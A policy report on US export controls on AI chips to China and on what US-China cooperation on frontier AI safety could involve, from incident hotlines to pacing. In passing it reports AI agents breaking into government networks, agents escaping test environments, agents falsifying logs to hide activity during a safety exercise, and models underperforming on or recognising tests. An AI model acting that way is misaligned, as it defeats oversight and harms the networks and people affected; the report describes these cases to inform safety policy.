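# Restricting a Country's Access to Compute While Seeking Its Cooperation on Frontier AI Safety

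## The two policies and why they pull against each other

The United States restricts China's access to the advanced chips used to train and run AI, and it also seeks China's cooperation in reducing the risks of the most capable systems. In November 2026 it pursued both policies within one week. On Monday 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad to rent chips they cannot freely buy. Three days later President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Xi called there for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

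Chip controls reflect a judgement that China would use powerful AI against American interests and should therefore have less of it. Seeking China's cooperation on safety also requires judging that its warnings and promises are worth having. The questions are whether a government can act on both judgements at once, under what conditions, and what the cooperation would consist of.

### Why governments control chips

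Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and running the finished model for users requires further chips. The cost of keeping up with the best systems multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what export controls on AI mean for countries without a frontier developer. The study also reports that the United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power.

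A government that wants to slow a rival's AI can control chips more easily than methods or data. Methods spread through published papers and the researchers who know them, and anyone can copy data. Chips are physical goods that have to be carried across borders, and making them requires a factory that costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips; TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them; and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits. American law reaches the foreign companies in this chain through "foreign direct product rules", which apply US licence requirements to certain goods that factories abroad make with American technology or software.

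Chip controls, though, mostly limit how much compute a country gets and do little to restrict how the country uses it. The same processor can help design a weapon or recommend products to shoppers, and an official inspecting a shipment can't tell from the hardware how it will be used.

### The controls from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, runs the US export control system. An exporter must apply to BIS for a licence to send a listed good to a listed country or buyer. BIS also announces how it will treat applications. It may weigh each one on its merits ("case-by-case review") or refuse it unless the applicant makes a strong case ("presumption of denial"). Because BIS can change this policy, the quantity of a chip that gets through can change a great deal even if the chip stays on the control list for years.

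The first broad controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and supplies for supercomputers and advanced chip factories in China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2022 rule a decisive shift because it targeted the country's supply of compute, whereas earlier measures had targeted particular Chinese firms.

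Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip that fell just outside the limits because its connections to neighbouring chips were slower. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on H800s. A year later BIS closed that gap by dropping connection speed as a test. According to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), the new rules took effect on 17 November 2023 and kept the earlier aims of limiting China's ability to obtain advanced chips, maintain supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. They also required a licence for chips going to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, a phrase that became important in 2026.

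The December 2024 package focused on China's ability to make such chips itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified it by citing the military uses of AI and advanced computing (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). Among other things, the package restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data.

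In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and added a control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. It also offered easier access to buyers who accepted security conditions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives 15 May 2025 as the compliance date for most of the framework's requirements. Exporters never had to comply, because the Trump administration announced that month that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

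The new administration tightened some controls and loosened others. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 rules, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on unsold stock. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. The new policy capped shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The seller also had to show that the exports would not take factory capacity away from American buyers, and that the Chinese buyer would screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

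The H200 has the same rated processing performance as the H100, which the 2022 rule had kept out of China. In a little over three years, the United States went from blocking sales of chips of that class to allowing them under a quota.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies could get compute without buying chips by renting time on chips in somebody else's data centre. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover this service because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that sold computing power into China.

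The other known gap was smuggling, in which a dealer declares a shipment for a buyer in one country but the servers go on to China. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* links the timing of the November rule to a public outcry over Nvidia's sales to firms suspected of smuggling. One was Megaspeed, a Singaporean company the US government had earlier investigated.

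The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with both gaps. It uses "Super Intelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence", in line with an executive order on terminology. Its main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the seller knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The provision also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

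"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For one chip,

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times R \times b,$$

where $R$ is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and $b$ is the length in bits of the numbers it handles. BIS then adds up the chips to which the covered companies have access, in one data centre or across several linked ones. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them cross the line; with Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, five racks do. This is small beside the clusters that train frontier models. The abandoned diffusion framework would have let a single customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, although that allowance counted shipments, where the new threshold counts access.

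A seller cannot claim ignorance of a data centre's customers. It must collect the centre's records of who they are and who owns them, and if the centre refuses to provide these, BIS presumes that the seller knew. A data centre that starts renting to covered Chinese companies needs a licence for the change of use, even if its chips arrived years earlier. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that centres already renting to such companies had 90 days to obtain one. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

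To curb smuggling, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Exports to about 40 countries already required such licences, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new requirement in these five countries if exporters file monthly reports. Other provisions make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign plants. The rule also formally ended the diffusion framework.

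Chinese companies can still rent chips in several ways. As written, the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre inside the United States, because those chips never left the country. Rentals under the threshold need no licence, and BIS may still grant licences for those above it.

The rule's legal footing is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's announcement, attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this attribution as a sign of a split inside the government.

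### Controlling models instead of chips

A government can also restrict access to the trained models themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski link the order to concern over what the models could do in cyberattacks. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning.

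A chip restriction limits what a country can build and run over the coming years, but it does nothing about systems that already exist. A restriction on a model takes effect within days, but it works only while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, because anyone with a copy can run the model without permission. It also doesn't stop a rival from training its own models. The November rule dropped the diffusion framework's control on weights while extending the controls on compute, so compute controls remain the main instrument against China and the main source of friction with it.

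### Risks that cross borders

Safety cooperation here means any joint or coordinated act to reduce severe risks from frontier AI, such as warning another country about an incident or agreeing to limit development. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report on the Shenzhen meeting, lists concerns the two countries share: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the use of AI to develop biological weapons, and AI agents that act online with little supervision. If militaries use AI, commanders may also come to rely on its recommendations in a crisis, which is dangerous.

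None of these dangers stays in the country where the AI was built, so neither government can contain them by regulating only its own companies. A pathogen spreads regardless of whose model helped to design it. Veja reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites. Open-weight models spread dangerous abilities further because anyone can download them. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network where an attacker needed 32 steps to gain full control. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, tested without their usual safeguards, completed it six or seven times.

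The two governments' interests do not coincide on every item. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its coding agent to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. This is a severe cross-border risk from AI, but Beijing would hardly help to remove it, and supporters of chip controls can cite it as easily as supporters of cooperation. The common interest is clearest for outcomes that neither government wants, such as a terrorist's biological weapon or an AI system that escapes its operators.

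### Four ways in which controls get in the way

Controls signal hostility. The November rule groups China with Russia and Iran, and its stated grounds are weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). A government that the rule describes this way may suspect that proposed safety limits are another attempt to hold it back. It is less clear how much this signal matters. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures over the rule and promised closer cooperation on AI in the same week. Resentment therefore does not automatically end talks, though it may still determine how much each side offers.

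Controls also give the restricted country something to bargain for. If China wants American chips and the United States wants Chinese cooperation on safety, Beijing can withhold cooperation until it gets the chips. Washington has shown since 2022 that it will change the terms, which makes waiting look more attractive. It refused the H100, then licensed the H200, and it reviews licences for rented compute case by case. China would have less reason to hold out if nobody expected the restrictions to change.

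Restricting compute can also make it risky to share safety information. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the two leaders agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. If a Chinese developer lost control of a model while training it on chips rented in Malaysia, a useful warning would identify the model and perhaps where it was running, which would show American officials where Chinese companies get their compute. The warning might also reveal someone's offence. BIS now takes the position that its 2023 wording, "for an entity", already covered some of these rentals, so arrangements that looked lawful when companies made them may count as violations.

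Chinese developers are open about some of their work. Jin and colleagues found that around major US policy events, developers' copying of open-source language-model projects for their own use rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects associated with China, against 0.012 for American ones. The timing does not prove that the controls caused the rise, but it suggests that a country under restriction can be open about its models. The incentive to keep quiet applies to hardware: how many chips a company has, where they are, and how it obtained them.

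The last mechanism operates in the restricting country, where officials who aim to keep a rival behind have to judge every safety exchange by whether it helps the rival catch up. Some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful, and a test that measures a model's skill at hacking can guide a developer who wants to improve it. American officials also have to consider Congress. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of chip sales to China, and an official who expects a hearing will probably withhold more than the security risk alone would justify.

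Lifting the controls would reduce only some of these obstacles. It would weaken the signal of hostility and the incentive to hide hardware, and chips would no longer be a subject of bargaining. But the fear of helping a rival would remain, because it comes from the rivalry rather than the controls.

There are four views on what to do. Some hold that the United States should tighten its controls first, because it would then negotiate from a secure lead and China would have more reason to accept limits. Others would treat chips and safety as separate issues, so that officials can keep exchanging warnings whatever happens to the controls. Critics of the controls want the United States to end them, because they believe the controls destroy the trust that cooperation depends on. A fourth group would give China access to chips in return for safety commitments that the United States can verify.

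## What cooperation on frontier AI safety would consist of

How far chip controls interfere with safety cooperation depends on what the two governments want to do together. An American official can warn Beijing about a runaway AI agent by sending one message, without promising anything. Both governments would have to change the plans of every large AI company on their territory to slow AI development. The table lists six forms of cooperation, roughly from least to most demanding.

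| Form | Who does what | What information passes | What each side gives up | Change in chip policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Officials and technical staff warn their counterparts of serious AI incidents | What the AI system is doing, what it has reached, how to stop it | Some secrecy about its companies' failures | None, though a warning may expose how a company got its chips |
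| Exchange of testing methods | Evaluators compare how they test models before release | Test designs, known pitfalls, perhaps results | Some technical know-how | None |
| Exchange of safeguards | Researchers share ways to keep models under control | Training, monitoring and containment techniques | Exclusive use of those techniques | None |
| Statements of principle | Leaders declare a rule that each country will follow | The rule itself | Freedom to act otherwise, if it keeps its word | None |
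| Joint testing of dangerous capabilities | Evaluators run agreed tests and compare results, or test each other's models | Findings about dangerous abilities, possibly access to closed models | Secrecy about what its best models can do | None, but access to some American models would need a licence |
| Pacing or limits | Governments make companies delay, slow or cap development | Development plans, compute use, proof of compliance | Speed, and perhaps its position relative to the other | Not strictly necessary, but hard to keep out of the talks |

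### What the two governments have announced

China and the United States issued separate texts after their September 2026 summit in Washington. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, China's foreign ministry announced a channel for AI incidents and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described much the same outcome in the Trump administration's preferred vocabulary. It calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

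In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. After the Shenzhen summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

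The talks have widened since the spring. In May Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). By September American AI agents had broken into several outside networks. *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the proposed notification system could now include warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world. A government could also use the system to explain that an autonomous system's action was not an attack.

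### What counts as an incident

The two governments have agreed to have a channel, but its usefulness depends on details they had not made public by mid-November. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written by Elmgren and Koh for the research group IAPS, proposes a detailed design. Messages would be voluntary, and sending or receiving one would place no obligation on either government.

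Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is hacked or misused, and which endangers life or property so seriously that it needs an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's performance does not qualify. They also exclude clearly hostile acts that one side attributes to the other state, which they would leave to other mechanisms. But in the first hours of an intrusion nobody may know whether it is an accident or an attack, and finding out is one of the main reasons to have the channel. The exclusion can therefore apply only once a government has reached a conclusion.

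Cooperation could include responding to a third country's AI system. A hotline proposal in Lawfare describes a hypothetical system that starts to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and tries to get into critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing might then have only minutes to act together.

### The threshold for notifying

Experts disagree about how serious an event has to be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Australian government health portal that an OpenAI agent entered had been Chinese, the incident would have met Triolo's test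 but probably not Chan's.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets a much higher bar, covering events that cause at least billions of dollars' worth of damage. That figure has the advantage of fitting both the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. But officials using it as a threshold for warnings would have to give notice based on how much damage an incident could cause, because a warning would be useless if they waited for the damage to happen.

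*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes criteria that allow for this. Officials would first rate the harm on a five-level scale. If the rating was too low to justify an alert by itself, they would still ask whether containing the incident needed help from other countries and whether it had done irreversible harm beyond the country where it began. A near miss could also justify an alert if it revealed a weakness that other developers might share, and the Australian case could qualify for that reason.

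A low threshold would produce more messages, which would give the staff practice but also expose each government to embarrassment more often. One solution is to share near misses in regular exchanges and reserve the emergency line for events that need immediate action. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from the formal notification of a particular incident. Elmgren and Koh draw on the same distinction for their channel. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident touching nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

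### Who sits at each end

Washington and Beijing already have a hotline and a separate defence phone line, but Elmgren and Koh doubt that either would work well in an AI emergency. The defence line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and neither line is staffed by specialists who could judge what an AI system is doing. Calls on the hotline have also gone unanswered for political reasons, after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001.

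They therefore want civilian agencies to run the new channel and to use it routinely, so that it works when needed. The US State Department could lead on the American side, since it already hosts a centre for exchanging nuclear notifications. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models by agreement with American developers, would supply the technical knowledge. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator, or the regulator could lead so that messages reach technical staff sooner.

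China's apparent counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, would be less suitable. It is a network of existing institutions that represents the country in international discussions. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), it did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself. If an American engineer needed to know within the hour whether a Chinese model could copy itself, someone at the regulator or the developer would have to answer. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues more generally that a channel endorsed by leaders leads to little unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step.

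### Why each country needs reporting rules at home

Private companies run most frontier models, and a government cannot warn another about an incident it does not know about. Triolo told VOA that both countries would need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other.

A company may delay reporting an incident because it fears lawsuits, a fall in its share price or a ban on its product, or because it does not understand what happened. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A reporting duty therefore has to cover incidents that a company only suspects, and set a deadline. Its designers also have to decide what the reports are for and who must submit them, which are two of the seven design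 choices that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies from existing literature.

Elmgren and Koh think reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start on the channel anyway because waiting for mature systems could take too long. China has at least included AI security incidents in its 2025 national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. A channel without reporting duties would still be somewhat useful, since the country under attack can usually tell that something is wrong and call to ask. But the official who answers may not know what happened, and the caller can mistake that for evasion.

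### How to protect sensitive details

A useful warning can be short. The receiving government needs to know what the AI system is doing, which networks it has reached and how to stop it, but it rarely needs the model's weights or design. Elmgren and Koh would restrict the channel to factual, technical information and exclude intelligence, accusations and wider disputes about AI policy. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan recommends "selective sharing", in which the two governments would begin with limited information about incidents, including what is already public, and add more over time.

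The receiver's use of an incident report matters as much as the sender's omissions. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, so a Chinese company that reported an incident could reasonably worry that its report would reach the officials who investigate illegal exports. The United States could promise to use incident reports only for safety. This would not require changing which chips it sells, but it would mean giving up some evidence against smugglers.

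### An example: an agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company tests an AI agent's hacking skills in a closed environment. The agent gets onto the internet, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and locks the staff out of patient records.

1. The hospital's technicians discover the intrusion and alert the Cyberspace Administration. They can see that the traffic comes from American servers, but they can't tell who is responsible.
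2. The company's engineers notice that the agent has left its test environment. They cut its connection and report the incident to CAISI, as a domestic reporting law would require.
3. CAISI's specialists check the report against the threshold. The event has crossed a border, it endangers patients and every hour counts, so it qualifies even under Chan's stricter test.
4. The State Department notifies China's foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. Its message gives the time of the escape, the internet addresses the agent used and the accounts it created. It adds that nobody told the agent to enter a hospital, and that copies may still be running.
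5. The Cyberspace Administration passes the technical details to the hospital, where staff disconnect the affected machines and restore the records. It then tells the Americans whether the intrusion has stopped.
6. Some weeks later, officials and engineers from both countries review what went wrong and whether the warning came soon enough.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent forum for such reviews, where the two countries would also agree beforehand on definitions and notification procedures. They model it on the regular meetings where the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea.

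The American message would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, because a government that had ordered the intrusion could send the same message. China would have more reason to believe it if the traffic stopped when the company said it had cut the connection, and if the hospital found the accounts the message described, but China would still have to decide whether to believe the rest.

The problem is harder the other way round. Suppose that a Chinese company loses control of an agent running on rented chips in Malaysia, and the agent enters a hospital's systems in Ohio. If the company can't shut the agent down remotely, someone has to ask the Malaysian data centre to do it. That requires knowing where the chips are, which is what the company would most like to hide. Chip controls could therefore delay the shutdown by hours, even if both governments wanted to cooperate.

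### Exchanging testing methods and safeguards

An exchange of testing methods would mostly involve specialists comparing how they look for dangerous abilities before a model's release, for example by "red teaming", in which testers play the part of attackers. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest starting with the risks that a model helps with cyberattacks or with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or makes errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at an event covered by China Daily, mentioned two further problems: how to measure the risk that a model escapes control, and how to test models that may behave differently once they recognise a test.

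The two sides could choose how much to reveal. A general description of a test gives away less than the test questions, and the results may expose weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed. People disagree about whether methods alone help a rival build stronger systems. But none of this would require transferring chips. The more immediate difficulty is getting the right people to attend. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, American technical experts met Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that the conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

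Safeguards are the measures that follow once a test has found a danger. They include alignment techniques, which train a model to do what people want, and control techniques, which confine it to a safe environment. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* gives Americans a reason to want to exchange safeguards with China: in one evaluation, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Better methods for training refusals could improve the next Chinese model, which people all over the world would download, though users can still remove an open-weight model's protections by altering it.

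Developers could also publish their safeguards instead of trading them. The Center for American Progress recommends this for alignment and control research in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and is open to some American work being published even if China does not reciprocate. It argues that safer Chinese models would benefit the United States too, and that better alignment gives no country a lasting advantage. The second argument is weaker, because better alignment can also make a model more useful.

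### Statements of principle

In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government thought the rule sensible for its own reasons and did not make its restraint conditional on the other's. The two negotiated only when and how to announce it. This is why statements of principle can survive a bad relationship. In 2026 Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI three days after the new chip rule.

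Such statements are easy to make partly because they leave a lot open. Bessent spoke of "major" military operations and of a human being "involved". An officer who approves a machine's recommendation after ten seconds is involved, and neither government can check how long officers take in the other's command posts. Xi said more broadly in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A shared principle can still help officers and officials who want to argue for caution inside their own system, but on its own it offers the other country little assurance.

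### Joint testing of dangerous capabilities

In the simplest version of joint testing, each country would run the same tests on its own models and the two would compare results. A more demanding version would let evaluators from one country test the other's models directly. The Center for American Progress notes that Chinese proposals have included "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The think tank recommends that a working group find out what Beijing means by this, and that Washington consult its allies before seriously considering any joint mechanism.

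Direct testing would require more from the United States than from China. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and American and British evaluators could test Kimi K3 without Beijing's help. The strongest American models are closed, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to its Mythos model. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep such access off the agenda because it is politically toxic in Washington. In July 2026 the US government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. Washington would have to relax its controls on models to let Chinese evaluators test it, regardless of its policy on chips.

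Shared results could also mislead. A developer might submit a weaker version of its model or train it to do badly on the test. The two sides would need to agree on which version to test and under what conditions, and joint testing would then begin to resemble arms control. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the event covered by China Daily that arms control is the wrong framework for now. He said the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the necessary data. He considers standards and guidelines more realistic.

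### Pacing and limits

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for it in an open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed, according to the Center for American Progress. The letter did not specify a method, but governments could delay the release of new models, cap the compute for a single training run, limit the use of AI to develop its own successors, or require a pause when tests reveal a specified danger.

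These methods would affect the two countries differently, so the choice of method also determines what happens to the gap between them. Suppose that Chinese developers trail American ones by six months. If everyone stops for three months, the gap stays at six months. If everyone accepts the same ceiling on capabilities, Chinese developers can keep working until they reach it, and the American lead disappears. If the ceiling applies to compute, it might at first bind only American companies, because chip controls already keep Chinese companies below it.

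For this reason, it is hard to keep chips out of a negotiation on pacing, even though the United States could in principle agree to slow down without selling China more chips. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China and also called for keeping the restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). A Chinese official who reads the two demands together may well conclude that the slowdown is meant for China.

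Washington was not receptive either. Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Bessent had said a few days earlier that the United States could not pause because China would not. His objection assumes that China would refuse, but the two governments could try to find out in talks. If China did agree to slow down, each side would need a way to check that the other was complying, which simpler forms of cooperation mostly don't require.

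### Two agendas for the talks

The Center for American Progress wrote its proposals for the September talks, and it wanted them to lead towards pacing. It listed five results to aim for:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a definition of the "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that researchers should publish advances in alignment and control;
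- a statement from Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control of AI.

MacCarthy and Schonander had set out a narrower programme in July. Government specialists would meet regularly and tell each other how they test models and reduce risks. Neither side would give anything up in return for action by the other, and they would discuss restrictions on releasing models, if at all, only after gradually building some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander would allow urgent calls between meetings but consider a full crisis mechanism with agreed red lines too ambitious for the next phase.

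Both agendas would keep export controls from dominating the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude the subject, while the Center for American Progress warns against letting Chinese complaints about the controls take up all the time. They disagree about the purpose of the talks. The Center for American Progress thinks AI is advancing so quickly that the governments should discuss limits now, and that a shared fear of losing control of it is enough basis to start. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that a demand for limits would turn a technical exchange into a negotiation, and that China would see any pressure on its open models as an attempt to hold it back.

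The dispute over the word "genuine" supports some of their caution. The Center for American Progress took the word from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which said the talks should distinguish real security threats from technological competition. Both governments can accept that distinction in general and still disagree about every case. For example, Washington could call a powerful Chinese open-weight model a security threat, and Beijing could answer that the Americans just dislike a cheaper competitor.

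CCTV also wanted Washington to prove that its rules bind American companies, through published rules and outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers this mostly done. That overstates the progress, since by its own account the federal framework for frontier models was still secret, and the audits it cites, under an Illinois law, do not begin until 2028.

Since then, the governments have announced something closer to the Brookings programme, with the red phone added. They have agreed on an incident channel and a continuing dialogue, and Bessent expects them to exchange testing practices. The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. In Shenzhen the leaders promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough. Neither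 government has publicly made pacing part of the dialogue.

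## The view that controls should be tightened first

After the September 2026 summit, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said its limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA. McGuire worked on China and technology in Joe Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He favours talking to China about AI safety. But he thinks Beijing will refuse any serious limit as long as it expects to catch up, and he wants Washington to use chip controls to end that expectation.

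### How a wider lead is supposed to produce an agreement

McGuire made this argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to build a biological weapon, and that preventing this will eventually take cooperation. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States, and that a smaller gap would let China threaten American security with its own AI and help Chinese companies win more of the world market.

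McGuire therefore expects Beijing to use safety talks to seek technology. He says its diplomats did this in Geneva in 2024, when they complained about export controls. He sees the same priority in chip smuggling and in "distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

A country that hopes to catch up has little reason to sign a limit that would keep it behind. McGuire doubts that China would keep to an agreement even if it signed one, because the United States could not verify compliance and China would not fear punishment.

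McGuire proposes widening the gap with China until its leaders see American AI as a profound danger to their security. He thinks they would then accept limits on China in exchange for an agreement that restrained the United States, even modestly. He expects them to comply because they would fear that Washington, with its superior models, would catch them cheating and retaliate.

### The alternatives he rejects

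Washington could instead loosen the controls and let China catch up. McGuire objects that the United States would then have to hope that China kept its promises and didn't turn its new capabilities against American interests. At the time of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* on the Beijing summit, the administration had licensed the sale of 750,000 H200 chips, but Beijing had not yet approved it. McGuire estimated in the briefing that delivering them would triple the AI computing power China could bring online that year.

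The United States could also keep its present policy and wait for an AI equivalent of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of that confrontation, the United States and the Soviet Union reached their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing. McGuire is unwilling to risk American security by waiting for a disaster, and a disaster might not make China more cooperative. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, technology analyst Kendra Schaefer writes that a major security incident might persuade Beijing to restrict open-weight models, but that its handling of COVID-19 suggests it would become more secretive rather than tell others what had happened.

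McGuire prefers what he calls "maximum pressure", alongside a dialogue that covers safety but not export controls. He would stop China from buying American AI chips, renting them abroad, smuggling them or making its own with American equipment. He would start the dialogue at once, because it could build relationships and help each government understand the risks, but he doesn't expect it to produce limits until the gap has grown.

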